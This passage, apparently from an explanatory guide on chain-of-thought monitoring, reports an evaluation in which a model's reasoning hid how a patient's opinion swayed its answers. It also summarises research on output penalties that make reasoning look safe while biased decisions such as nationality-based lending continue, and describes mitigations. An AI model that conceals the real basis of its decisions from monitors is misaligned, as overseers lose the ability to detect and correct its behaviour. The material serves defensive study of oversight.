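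One of OpenAI's evaluations tests for something close to hidden use. It adds a patient's opinion to a health question, measures whether the model's answers shift, and has a monitor try to detect the influence. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning often gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed evidence in the final answers.

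The method gives a lender the examples that are hardest to find. A swap test can identify decisions that depend on nationality, and the lender can then measure how often its monitor flags the summaries behind them. This rate directly estimates *h*, the alarm rate on hidden use.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. Deciding a loan by nationality is one of those tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the results show that it is important to have ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

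### When rewards on the output change the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that even when training penalises only the output, a model's reasoning can come to look safe while the bad behaviour continues. One cause is that a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise that style to its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. The other is that the reasoning comes first and influences the answer, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding those answers reinforces the reasoning too.

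For example, a lender might penalise mentions of nationality only in the letter to the applicant and use a separate monitor to check the summary. The penalty could still remove nationality from the summary, because mentioning it there makes the letter more likely to mention it too. The monitor would then stop flagging nationality even though nobody had trained the agent against that monitor, and the decisions might still depend on nationality.

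The researchers introduced two mitigations, one for each cause, which improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training. In principle, a designer could limit generalisation by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer. The designer could address the other cause by leaving the output penalty out of the reward that trains the reasoning, much as MONA leaves the loan decision out of the sender's reward. Both changes would still let the task reward shape the reasoning.

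*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to write reasoning that a monitor can use. To keep the model from giving its words private meanings, the method penalises it when the same reasoning starts leading to different outputs. This training substantially restored monitorability in models where researchers had deliberately degraded it, including some trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been degraded. Because this approach makes monitorability part of the training objective, the final check has to use something the training did not optimise, such as the ceiling test or swaps on new applications.
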